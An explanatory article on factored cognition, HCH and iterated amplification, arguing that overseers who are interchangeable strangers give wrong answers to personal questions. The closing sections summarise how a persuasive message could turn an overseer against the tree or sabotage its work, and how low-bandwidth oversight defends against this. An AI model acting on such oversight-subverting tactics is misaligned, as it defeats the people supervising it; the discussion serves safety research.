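# Interchangeable overseers in factored cognition and HCH, and what happens when the question is personal

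## What are factored cognition and HCH, and who answers the questions in them?

Factored cognition answers a hard question by splitting it into small subquestions and giving each one to a worker who sees only a little of the whole. Somebody higher up then combines the workers' answers into a reply to the original, or root, question. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised version in which a human answers questions with the help of copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Both ideas come from AI safety research, and their proponents hope to use them to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for one person to check.

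The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined HCH in 2016. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, worked on the practical side, running experiments with paid participants. Its later guide *Factored Cognition*, written with language models in mind, describes factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Shi, Christ and colleagues point out in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight of AI still ultimately depends on human judgement. They list iterated amplification, a training method closely tied to HCH, among the proposals for extending the reach of that judgement.

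An overseer is whoever answers, splits or judges a question at one point in the tree, and both schemes let any overseer take any place in it. Swapping overseers is harmless when the right answer is the same for everyone. For example, 351 times 5019 is 1,761,669 no matter who asks or who calculates it. Swapping is less obviously harmless when the question is personal, meaning that its right answer depends on the circumstances or values of the person it concerns.

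### Why split a question?

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the text of a 2019 talk, opens with a person deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. This person is the principal, who makes the decision and lives with the result. A good answer has to account for facts such as the risks and costs of the procedure, and it has to fit the principal's preferences and how they weigh different kinds of reasons. Doctors know the medicine, former patients know what the operation is like, and AI systems may come to know more than either, but the principal cannot assume that any of them has the principal's interests at heart. The talk therefore supposes that the experts care only about the score their answers receive, which might be a payment for a human or a reward signal in training for an AI model.

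Suppose expert A says no, because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and expert B says yes, because over ten years the operation saves time and more money than it costs. The principal must decide which expert to reward, but the outcome may take years to appear and may be hard to interpret even then. Checking the experts' reasoning is no easier, since the principal consulted them because they know more.

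Answers to small questions are easier to judge. Suppose two experts are asked which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts mention in connection with the choice. One replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and the other replies "fraud, cancer risk". The principal can read the ten posts and reward the reply that fits them better. Other questions, such as which factors deserve consideration at all, are harder than this one but easier than the root question. The principal can't judge two lists of factors directly, but can do so after learning what the Reddit posts and the most recent clinical trial mention. Ought wanted to work this way all the way from the root question down, basing each judgement on the answers to easier questions until the questions are easy enough to judge directly.

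All this assumes that every question can be split into easier ones whose answers settle it, which *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. The hope is that the splitting can continue until it reaches questions a smart person can answer in fifteen minutes. If questions at some level of difficulty can't be split this way, performance may stall there.

### HCH as a recursion

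Christiano wrote his definition in January 2016 and posted it again as paulfchristiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*. Take a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. With H for the human and q for a question, this becomes:

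HCH(q) = the answer H gives to q when H may put questions to HCH.

Christiano offered HCH as the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment". His hopes for it depended on the human being suitably prudent and wise. The definition leaves the choice of H open, though how well HCH works depends heavily on that choice.

HCH is defined in terms of itself, and in the comments under the post Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion stops, since a perfect copy of Hugh will pass his question to the machine if the real Hugh does. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way but described one that works, in which Hugh answers whatever he can alone and splits anything too complicated into parts. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses multiplication as an example. Asked for 351 times 5019, H can ask one copy for 300 times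 5019 and another for 50 times 5019, then add the results and one more 5019. Each product is easier than the original, and the copies can split it again until only single digits remain.

Requiring subquestions to get simpler saves time and also helps ensure that each question has only one answer. If H passes q on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, the definition reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which any answer satisfies. Suppose instead that every question has a size, a whole number, and that H only asks questions smaller than the one he is answering. He must then answer the smallest questions unaided. Those answers determine the answers to questions one size up, and so on to the root, so each question has exactly one answer, provided that H always responds the same way to the same information. In the comments, paulfchristiano conceded that without some such ordering, HCH has a whole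 class of solutions, and someone has to rule out the bad ones. The commenter cousin_it had suggested a bad one, a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same universal answer.

Rafael Harth, also in the comments, pointed out that HCH is a family of schemes, HCH(h, t), where h is the human and t is the time each copy has to think. A copy's clock stops while it waits for an answer, so every consultation seems instantaneous to it. The tree may be infinitely large. Ought needed a version that real people could run, so it gives H fifteen minutes and limits the number of calls to H. It writes f(x, n) for a procedure that solves task x with at most n calls. Each H receives a budget of calls and decides how much of it a subquestion may use. The budget forces the process to stop even if H splits the questions poorly. HCH is the limiting case in which n has no bound.

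Estimates of what such a tree could achieve are rough guesses. cousin_it asked about ten levels of copies, each with one day and ten queries (about 1.1 billion copies in all). paulfchristiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, assuming the copies could also pass each other pointers to stored material. He added that most people are less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

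### Training a model to imitate the tree

An HCH tree can't be built in practice because it would need a vast number of copies of one person. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out iterated amplification, which trains an AI model to approximate the tree's answers without building it. A human H receives a question, asks a model X a subquestion, gets an answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times before writing a final answer. X then learns to predict the final answer from the question alone. At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively working unaided, and X learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use those answers from X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns these as well, and the cycle continues. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and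 combines answers, and it generates most of the training data.

If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* explains why, using a human named Hannah as H. The latest model imitates Hannah working with the previous model, which imitated Hannah working with the one before it, and so on. To the extent that each imitation succeeded, the whole system behaves like Hannahs consulting Hannahs. Compressing an HCH tree into a trained model loses some of the tree's abilities, such as playing perfect chess by exploring every line of play.

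The evidence in the 2018 paper is narrow. Christiano and colleagues tested five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of H. The method learned these tasks almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues state that these experiments leave open whether humans can split interesting real-world questions.

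### Producing answers and judging them

Overseers can split up the work of producing an answer, which is called factored generation, or the work of judging which of two given answers is better, which is called factored evaluation. Ought's work changed from generation to evaluation in March 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the difference with a trivial task. In factored generation, a participant is asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In factored evaluation, the participant is told that one expert answered "dog" and another "cat", and picks the better answer.

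Ought made the change for several reasons. If experts or AI models can already produce good answers, rebuilding those answers from fragments has little point. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation needed extremely large trees for any task complex enough to be interesting. Finally, a model can only copy a demonstration, but a choice between two answers gives it a reward that distinguishes better behaviour from worse.

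Factored evaluation is recursive too. A judge who cannot choose between two answers asks the experts a subquestion. The experts give two answers to that, and a different judge chooses between them, asking further subquestions if necessary. The process ends when a judge chooses without asking anything.

### The surgery question and its overseers

The laser eye surgery question has the following tree, with the subquestions that Ought proposed for it:

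- Should I get laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses?
  - Which factors should I consider?
    - Which factors do the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss?
    - Which factors does the most recent clinical trial mention?
  - How do the two options compare on those factors?
  - Given that comparison, what should I decide?

Later branches depend on earlier ones. Whoever compares the options needs the list of factors, and whoever decides needs the comparison, so an overseer higher up must copy earlier answers into later questions. The same tree works for generation and for evaluation. In generation, the overseer at "Which factors should I consider?" writes a list. In evaluation, that overseer chooses between two lists that experts supplied, and the overseer at the root chooses between expert A's no and expert B's yes.

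In HCH, every overseer is a copy of the same human. If that human is the principal, the word "I" refers to the same person throughout the tree. The copy who reads the Reddit posts and the copy who makes the decision share the same eyesight, savings and dread of operations, so the question does not need to mention them. But HCH does not require that human to be the principal. A principal could also put the question to an HCH built from somebody else, and then no copy in the tree would start out knowing anything about the case.

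Christiano and colleagues explain that in iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer exists only in how the human overseer combines subanswers, which usually involves values as well as facts. In their example, someone choosing between two designs for a public transit system must decide how to compare the benefits and what kinds of risk to accept. They hope that X will learn these judgements from H along with the skill of combining answers. In the surgery question, most of this weighing happens at "Given that comparison, what should I decide?", and a trained system would learn how to do it from H.

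Recent AI systems use the same kind of tree with copies of a model at every node. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model delegates subtasks to further runs of itself. Each run starts with an empty working text and returns only its result. With working text of size S, such a model can solve problems whose number of steps is exponential in S, while a standard model would need a text of exponential length. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the run that works on a subproblem likewise reads only its own part of the text, and its scratch work never reaches the run that called it. Here too, a single party answers at every node, but that party is not the principal, and each copy's only information about the principal is what its text contains.

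When people do the work, the overseers are usually paid strangers. In 2026, Shi and colleagues recruited 416 raters through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. In one set-up, a model split each task into subtasks, filled in the answers for which its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

Ought hired contractors, and its designs divided even a single position in the tree among several of them. A real person cannot freeze while waiting for the answer to a subquestion, so Ought preferred to pause the task and have a new worker continue from the written notes. This lost anything the earlier worker had in mind but did not write down. "H" is then a job that many people do in turn. In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had each participant judge one step of an argument about a film review without seeing the other steps.

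The eye surgery question was an illustration for the talk. In the experiments at the time, these contractors worked on reading comprehension questions with clear right answers. Ought planned to move on later to questions about what people should do, or would like to do, given their preferences.

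## What does it mean for overseers to be interchangeable?

Overseers are interchangeable when any one of them could replace any other without changing the answer, apart from random error. They may all be copies of one person, different people who follow the same instructions closely enough to answer alike, or a pool of people who differ but whose errors are random and cancel out. These cases are easy to confuse because in each one, whoever designs the tree can ignore who works where. But they depend on different assumptions, and a personal question makes each harder to satisfy for a different reason.

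### Copies, trained workers and pools

HCH as paulfchristiano defined it uses copies of Hugh, so replacing one overseer with another brings in nobody new. Two copies with the same question, information and time to think will give the same answer, though it may be a bad one. If Hugh wrongly believes that laser eye surgery wears off within a year, every copy believes it too, so swapping copies won't expose the mistake.

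Trained workers are different people, and their agreement comes from their instructions. Almost anyone told to copy out the prices on a clinic's website will return the same list. Two workers asked whether those prices are reasonable will reliably agree only if the instructions define "reasonable". The agreement also has to be very close, because a tree has many positions. Suppose replacing a worker has a 1% chance of changing the answer at that worker's position, independently of the others. If someone replaces every worker in a tree of 100 positions, the chance that all the answers stay the same is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Many of the changes would not affect the final answer, but one in the wrong place could reverse it.

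Members of a pool don't have to agree. Suppose they estimate the cost of an operation, and each estimate is the true cost plus a random error that averages zero. If the errors are independent and have a typical size of σ, the average of n estimates has a typical error of σ/√n, so averaging a hundred estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of σ. Voting also helps. If each overseer picks the right one of two answers 70% of the time, a majority of three picks it 78% of the time. Both calculations assume that the overseers err independently and tend towards the right answer. If most of the pool shares a misconception, consulting more members makes the wrong answer more likely.

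### Saunders's three pictures of the human in HCH

In February 2019 the AI safety researcher William Saunders argued that one way of picturing the human in HCH gives the wrong idea of why the scheme might be safe. In that picture the human is Bob, a worker hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Bob sees only his own question and has a short time to answer it or send subquestions to other workers. The case for safety there is that Bob means well, thinks with human concepts, and has to write to the other workers in language that someone could monitor, so one might expect the whole system to reason roughly as humans do and to reflect human values. This picture uses the pool sense, since Bob has no special instructions and any other worker could replace him.

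Saunders also described two other pictures. In one, the human is a lookup table. A team of AI safety researchers led by Alice writes down 100 million possible queries that they claim capture all human reasoning. For each query, they add the subquestions to ask and some simple code that combines the answers. The safety of the result depends on whether the team designed good rules, and the team can support its case with proofs, demonstrations and its knowledge of the field.

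In the other picture, Alice's team writes a manual on how to split questions, and Bob studies it and applies it. The team monitors his work and has run many experiments with people like him, so it knows what kinds of answers to expect. Saunders compares this with translation. Nobody has the time or space to write out German versions of every ten-word English sentence, but people can learn to translate any of them. Bob with his manual is in effect a compressed lookup table, and the team needs him only because the full table is too large to write down. This is the trained-worker sense of interchangeability, and the full lookup table is its extreme case, in which the instructions cover everything and there is no worker to swap.

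Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) had already explained how a lookup table could replace a person. Some versions of iterated amplification allow each overseer only a very small input, an arrangement known as low-bandwidth oversight. If the number of possible inputs is finite, someone could in principle record what the human does with each one and use the record instead of the human. Between 10⁸ and 10³⁰ possible inputs corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of typical English. Alice's 100 million queries are at the bottom of that range, which corresponds to about ten words per query. If a tree of lookup tables could not do some task, a tree of humans restricted in this way could not do it either.

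Saunders accepted that the Mechanical Turk picture might be safer than a computation with no humans in it, but he thought it was an incomplete argument for safety. He would find it hard to trust such a system to keep growing without, for example, deliberately or accidentally handing control to an unsafe process. Bob's good intentions offer limited protection because he may not recognise the danger from the one question he sees. Alice's team can at least look for such dangers while designing the rules. Saunders left open how much of this design work is necessary.

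A commenter objected that the stronger pictures lose part of HCH's appeal, which was that it would learn to reason in ways people endorse, so researchers would not have to find and solve every problem in advance. With a lookup table, researchers would have to do that work themselves. Saunders agreed to some extent. He pointed out that Bob can still understand a question with a typo that a lookup table might not handle, although a worker who sees so little can notice and correct only a limited range of errors.

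None of these accounts includes the principal. Bob does not know who asked about eye surgery, and neither did Alice's team when it wrote the table or the manual. A better manual would make a thousand Bobs more consistent, but their advice would still reflect the team's idea of a good answer. That consistency becomes a fault when the people asking need different advice.

### One answer for two people

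Ans(q, h) is the answer that overseer h gives to question q, and T(q, p) is the right answer for principal p. The standard for "right" comes from *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which defines human values roughly as whatever makes people choose one option over another, corrected by reflection and with allowance for differences between groups. Applied to individuals, this makes T(q, p) the answer that p would choose after suitable reflection.

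Now let two principals, p₁ and p₂, ask "Should I get laser eye surgery?" in the same words, and assume the following:

- **Same answer from everyone:** Ans(q, h) does not depend on h.
- **No information about the principal:** q does not reveal who is asking, and the overseers have no other way to find out.
- **Different right answers:** T(q, p₁) is not the same as T(q, p₂).

Nothing that could affect the answer differs between the two cases, so both principals receive the same answer, a. If a were right for both, then T(q, p₁) and T(q, p₂) would both equal a, which contradicts the last assumption. So a is wrong for at least one of them. Using smarter overseers, adding more of them, or splitting the question better would not change this, as long as nobody in the tree learns anything about the person asking.

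The damage depends on how much people differ. If surgery is right for 60 out of 100 people who ask, the best single answer is yes, and it misleads the other 40.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the assumptions. Ought built the assumption that everyone answers alike into its notation, f(x, n), which specifies the task and the budget of calls but not which person H is. The notation could be extended to let different overseers answer differently, but variation alone doesn't help. Suppose each overseer answers yes 60% of the time regardless of who asks. The 60 people who need a yes get it with probability 0.6, and the 40 who need a no get it with probability 0.4. On average, 52 of the 100 get the right answer, compared with 60 if every overseer always answered yes. Doing better requires answers that vary with the principal, so someone has to match overseers to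 principals.

Averaging does not solve the problem either. Suppose a pool estimates how much a year without glasses would be worth to p. Let A(q) be the average estimate across the whole pool and σ the typical spread around it. The expected squared error of an average of n estimates is then

(A(q) − T(q, p))² + σ²/n.

Averaging the answers of more overseers reduces the error from the spread among them, but not the error from the gap between the pool's average and the principal's own answer. If the pool's average is £300, the spread is £200 and this principal would pay £1,000, the typical error is about £728 with one overseer and about £700 with a hundred.

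To deny that the overseers lack information about the principal, we have to give them some, either by adding it to the question or by letting them ask for it. The two principals then no longer submit the same question. If the added description d covers everything relevant, the overseers can answer "What should a person like d do?", which has the same right answer whoever asks it. The open questions are then whether any description is complete enough and whether it reaches every overseer who needs it. This is especially hard with low-bandwidth overseers, because ten words leave little room for both a question and a description of the principal.

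One could also deny that the right answers differ by arguing that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Reflection could bring two people's values closer together, but their eyesight and savings would still differ. A more promising reply is that a question can have several acceptable answers. T(q, p) is then a set, and the argument applies only if the sets for p₁ and p₂ don't overlap. A conditional answer might belong to both, such as "Have the surgery if you dislike glasses more than you fear the risk of complications". But each principal still has to apply the condition to their own case, and so takes over the last step of the overseers' work.

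The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, by contrast, accepted in an online discussion that people's values differ but did not think the differences especially important for safe AI. He thought that aligning an AI with what one randomly chosen person wants would probably turn out reasonably well, and would at least avert nearly all of the risk of catastrophe. That may be a fair standard for preventing disaster, but someone choosing whether to have an operation needs a stricter one, because an answer that suits a randomly chosen stranger may be wrong for them.

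### Copies of the principal and copies of someone else

The argument does not apply to HCH built from copies of the principal. Any copy in p₁'s tree can take any position in it, which is harmless because every copy has p₁'s memories and values. But p₂ consults a different tree, made of copies of p₂, so the two principals can get different answers to identically worded questions. The argument applies when overseers are also interchangeable between trees, so that anyone may answer for anyone.

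Suppose instead that both principals consult an HCH built from a surgeon. The copying is just as perfect and the overseers agree just as closely, but both principals get the surgeon's answer. The same contrast applies to lookup tables. A table that recorded how the principal responds to each input would reproduce the principal's values, while one written by Alice's team reproduces the team's. The problem comes from replacing the principal with other people, not from copying itself.

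Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed testing whether people without some expertise could get expert-quality work from an AI model that might have it. Discussing her proposal, Wentworth called the problem old and largely unsolved, and gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would usually produce a much better contract than the two of them together.

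His other example was a customer who knows his own life but knows nothing about mortgages. Even though the salesman wants to find him the best mortgage, Wentworth thought this customer would probably end up with a worse one than a customer who understood mortgages himself, and he said he had seen this happen.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the business owner might do as well as the expert after studying the relevant law for a year. A year of study is usually too expensive, but in HCH a team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the owner might draft an equally good contract. Wentworth asked why many copies thinking briefly should match one person thinking for a long time. Shah conceded that the comparison need not be literally true. The safety argument requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert.

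Cotra defended the intuition with the example of buying a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, each with dozens of features that matter to her. If she had many clones of herself, each could examine one feature of one neighbourhood. Other clones would combine these reports into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and the neighbourhoods would then be compared in pairs until one remained. Wentworth observed that this assumes the problem can be split up, and Cotra agreed. Christiano added that HCH might resemble a human thinking for a long time if all went well, but that nobody yet knew whether it would.

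Shah's reply depends on copying the owner. The copies begin with no legal knowledge, but they can acquire it by reading statutes and past cases, which are the same for everyone. A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the lawyer would know the law but not what the owner wanted. They could not learn that in a law library, so they would have to ask the owner or guess. Similarly, in the mortgage case, copies of the customer could learn how fixed and variable rates differ, but copies of the salesman could not work out from rate tables how secure the customer's job is or how much a rise in payments would worry him.

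Copies have a further advantage because the owner's wishes are only a "rough intuitive idea". A copy can recognise an unacceptable clause even if the owner could never have written a rule against it in advance. But copies also share the owner's uncertainty. Wentworth remarked in the same discussion that it is hard enough to work out whether one person, such as himself, wants a given decision. So Ans(q, p) can differ from T(q, p) even when every overseer is p.

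A participant in another discussion of HCH pointed out that H, the unit being copied, could be a small team instead of one person. If the team were a mortgage customer and an adviser, each copy would start with knowledge of both the customer's life and the mortgage market. A team without the customer would have the same problem as the salesman. Nobody can copy a customer, and how closely a person or model could approximate one is a separate problem.

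### Workers who are not copies

Real workers differ from one another in ways that copies do not, which matters for any attempt to test HCH with hired people. Wentworth compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would fail as real bureaucracies do. Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that real people, unlike copies, have different interests and values, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. He noted that economists' models of firms and markets depend on this fact, and that most of the inefficiencies they explain would disappear without it. Shah agreed that identical agents would have less office politics.

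Wei Dai was quite sceptical of HCH in general, but his point counts against treating a tree of contractors like a tree of copies. Contractors may protect their pay, take credit for other people's work, or care about different things. If a tree of contractors failed because of such conflicts, that would be weak evidence against a tree of copies, which have no conflicting interests. An argument that copies would cooperate well also gives little assurance that contractors would.

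Wentworth replied that coordination is hard even among people who share a goal. He had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone seemed to want the same thing. He also described a failure that could affect even a tree made of the principal's copies. An overseer far down the tree ignores the subquestion and instead argues persuasively that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Overseers further up pass on the replies that persuade them, so in a very large tree the most persuasive messages reach the root whether or not they are true.

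Another participant supported Wentworth with a story from a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then switched to charging one dollar per "microcovid", a unit of infection risk, and let each person decide which activities were worth the price. They trusted one another to report risks honestly, but they still needed the price because it is hard to know what an activity is worth to somebody else.

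A tree of helpful strangers would lack the same knowledge. An overseer can want the best for the principal and still not know how much the principal would give up for a walk with friends. A copy of the principal would at least have the principal's own sense of this.

Differences in values also undermine the pool sense, because they are not random errors around the principal's values. A commenter on Cotra's proposal imagined crowd workers who on average oppose abortion and experts who on average favour a right to it. Their disagreement need not come from errors that more votes would correct, and averaging either group's answers would only measure that group's opinion. A manual could make all the workers give the same answer, but someone would first have to choose that answer, and a manual written for everyone cannot reflect each principal's values.

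## Why do these schemes rely on interchangeable overseers?

In a May 2018 talk, Ought proposed to "pretend that all humans are essentially identical", while calling this obviously false. This simplified the problem to how a model could learn one way of working from the recorded actions of many people. Designers have other reasons to make the same assumption: the definition of HCH, the wish to reuse old answers, the fear that someone could manipulate an overseer, and the price of people's time.

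These reasons are good when a question has the same answer for everyone. If the principal wants to know what the latest trial of laser eye surgery found, it makes sense to hire a competent reader, keep the answer for the next person who asks, and train a model on it. Some of the reasons are weaker when the question is personal and the overseer has to be one particular person.

### One human in the definition

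The definition of HCH contains a single human, H, who answers the root question and every subquestion below it. Suppose a designer wants different people in different positions. The designer then needs a rule, a(q′, h), that says who answers subquestion q′ when person h asks it, and the definition becomes:

HCH(q, h) = the answer h gives to q when h may put any subquestion q′ to HCH(q′, a(q′, h)).

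A scheme with only one human, H, doesn't need a rule for choosing who answers each question. With several people, the quality of the answer also depends on that rule, and someone has to show that it sends each question to the right person. Even in Christiano's market version of HCH, the many traders all predict what one human would say after consulting the market.

This reason calls for copies of one person, H, and it still holds if the overseer has to be the principal, because the principal can be H. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) says that whether HCH does what people want is likely to depend heavily on "the specific humans used" and on how they answer questions. He adds that H must be able to break hard tasks into easier ones. The people who supply the training data need this skill, but an arbitrary untrained person does not. A designer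 who is free to choose H will therefore look for someone good at splitting questions, whereas a personal question calls for the principal, who may never have tried it.

### One policy for a model to learn

Ought planned to give each question its own workspace, a page with the question, any notes so far and the answers to subquestions. A worker would read the page and take one action, such as asking a subquestion or replying. From many workers' recorded actions, a model would learn a single function that takes a page and returns the next action, as if one person had taken them all. Ought called this function the human policy. Ought wanted a different worker on every page, for perhaps 15 minutes, so that nobody could use knowledge from other pages without writing it down. Someone who worked through the whole tree of questions would remember earlier pages, and the recordings would miss part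 of what led to each action.

A single trained model in every position also avoids the conflicting interests that trouble human organisations, as Christiano and colleagues note.

If two workers act differently on identical pages, nothing in the model's input explains the difference, so the model can learn only how often workers choose each action. This does little harm if workers' errors are random, because more recordings will make the right action clear. But if workers have different values, training settles their disagreement in a way nobody chose.

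In the usual method of training language models on human judgements, annotators choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give each response a single score that predicts their choices. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this method treats the annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise, and that it has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) identifies the same assumption behind majority voting, which keeps the most common label and discards the rest.

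Where annotators really disagree, the reward model in effect holds an election. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, it ranks responses by a voting rule known as the Borda count:

Borda(y) = the share of annotators who prefer y to an alternative y′, averaged over the alternatives.

Suppose the possible responses to the surgery question are "have it now", "wait a year" and "never have it". Of 100 annotators, 55 rank them in that order, and the other 45 rank "wait a year" first, "never have it" second and "have it now" last. "Have it now" beats each alternative with 55% of annotators, so its score is 0.55. "Wait a year" beats "have it now" with only 45% of annotators but beats "never have it" with all of them, so its score is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725. The trained model will favour waiting, although most annotators prefer surgery now. A compromise may be reasonable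 for a group that has to share one decision, but people can each decide separately about their own eyes.

The choice of annotators can also change individual answers without changing averages. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared crowd workers with screened experts who had judged the same pairs of responses from six language models. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet they ranked the six models in the same order. The ranking was stable in large part because there were so few models. Jha estimates that in a ranking of ten, switching groups would displace at least one model 86% of the time. The reversals matter to a principal even when the ranking is stable, because a principal receives a single answer. They do not measure differences in values alone, however, since experts and crowd workers differ in knowledge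 as well as taste.

A model that learns one function can still treat people differently if its input describes them. *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace* (Stuhlmüller, 2017) describes an early plan of this kind at Ought. In its example, Bob asks how to find a girlfriend, and the workspace collects notes about Bob, relevant considerations and things to discuss later. The system can also send the user a question. The plan treats the crowd members who supply the actions as interchangeable, but not the users.

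Another option is to give each person a small part of the model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns K basic scoring functions from everyone's comparisons and represents each person by K weights, one for each function. A newcomer has to make very few comparisons, because the system has to learn only their weights. This should work if the newcomer's tastes are a mixture of tastes already in the pool. However, the weights capture only how someone judges answers, and don't include facts about them such as the condition of their eyes or the size of their savings.

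The training argument therefore still partly holds, because anyone can provide thousands of examples of how to split a question, even if the principal has to make the final judgement.

### Stored answers and the word "I"

Much of the work in a tree is repetitive. Ought proposed that before showing a page to a worker, the software should check whether any worker had already seen an identical page and, if so, repeat the recorded action. Ought expected this to save a lot of work on simple, common jobs. For example, applying an operation to every item in a list always involves the same steps: check whether the list is empty, take the first item, apply the operation and move on to the rest.

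Ought extended the idea with pointers, which are labels for data that a worker has not looked at. Suppose a worker sees "What is #1 times #2?" and asks a subquestion without opening either label. The worker's choice of subquestion cannot have depended on the numbers, so the software can repeat it for any two numbers.

Ought (2018) reported a demonstration by its engineer Derek Elkins. His program, Affable, stored human actions and could export them as readable code. Elkins used it to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. After a human had worked through two small expressions, the program could evaluate all later ones by itself, including expressions whose evaluation never ends.

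Ought had intended to put off extensive experiments until it had a web app with this kind of automation, but to gather evidence sooner, it ran its early group experiments on apps that lacked it. Ought also had ideas for going beyond exact matches, such as software that learns when two differently worded questions mean the same thing, or a model that imitates H on pages nobody had seen before. It warned that such a model would need a way to determine when to abstain, because even a fairly low rate of mistaken matches could lead to a sequence of inappropriate actions.

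Stored actions work for the lambda calculus because an expression has the same value no matter who asks. Suppose Ana asks "Should I have the surgery?", and an overseer who happens to know her situation rightly says yes. Later Ben, for whom the right answer is no, asks the question in the same words. The software finds an exact match and gives him Ana's answer without any human seeing his question, although "I" now refers to Ben. If no answer had been stored, an overseer would have read the question and could have asked Ben about his situation.

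Pointers solve part of the problem. If a label replaces "I", the question becomes "Should #1 have the surgery?" An overseer who leaves the label closed can ask "How healthy are #1's eyes?" and "How much does #1 dislike glasses?", and the software can reuse these subquestions for anybody. But someone has to open the label to reach a verdict, and its contents then become part of the page, so the software can't reuse the verdict in the same way. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a person matter, the question has 2²⁰ versions, or about a million, and most people's version will not have a stored answer. Stuhlmüller similarly pointed out that a system that replies only when it has seen exactly the same conversation before will almost never reply.

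AI services now face the same problem, because their users often ask similar questions and running a language model afresh each time costs money. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports that about 31% of queries resemble earlier ones. Semantic caching reuses a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an earlier one. *MemBoost* (2026) explains that the user may then get the answer to a different question that only looks similar. *SemanticALLI* (2026) attributes such errors to the prompt, which can be ambiguous and leave out constraints that determine whether an answer is correct.

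One remedy, used in *ContextCache* (2025), is to compare the conversations as well as the questions, so that similar questions can receive different answers depending on what came before. This would help if Ben had already mentioned a problem with his eyes. But if he and Ana both open with the question, their histories are identical because both are empty.

Some of the work on personal requests can still be reused. According to *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), "Check email from Alice" and "Check email from Bob" require the same steps with one name changed. A personal assistant can store those steps, much as Ought's software could store the subquestions about #1, but it still has to fetch the right person's email.

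Reusing answers requires closer agreement among overseers than training does. Errors cancel out when many overseers in a pool answer independently, but a store of saved answers repeats one overseer's answer, including any mistakes, whenever the question comes up. The overseers therefore have to be copies, or workers trained to answer alike. Ana could instead have her own store, which would keep her answers to questions containing "I" until her circumstances changed, and still use a shared store for facts about clinical trials. But a personal store would save much less work than a shared one, since few people ask themselves the same question many times.

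### Overseers who see very little

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano begins his security argument with attacks, which are messages that could turn an overseer against the rest of the tree. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy of Christiano to sabotage the work. If copies misbehave only occasionally and at random, say one day in a million, a large group can cope because it will rarely contain more than one bad member at a time. But an argument that persuades one copy will also persuade ten copies who read it, so using identical overseers offers no protection.

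His defence is low-bandwidth oversight, which limits how much overseers may read, both in the questions they receive and in the answers to their subquestions. They handle anything larger through a pointer, without reading it. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, designers can search it for attacks before they run the system.

Christiano estimated how many queries such a search could cover. One person writing a test query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. He suspected that even slightly selective testers would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so it seemed easy to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contained an attack. He felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among that many queries, "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, and unsure about the range between.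 These figures are intuitions, and no experiment supports them.

Saunders treated the two figures as sizes for the set of possible inputs, the smaller probably safe and the larger probably unsafe, and converted them into lengths of text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10,000², or 10⁸, two-word phrases and 10,000⁷, or 10²⁸, seven-word phrases. The range is therefore roughly two to seven arbitrary words, or 10 to 38 words of typical English, which is more predictable. By comparison, Ought considered experiments in which each workspace could receive or send up to 400 characters, or about 70 words.

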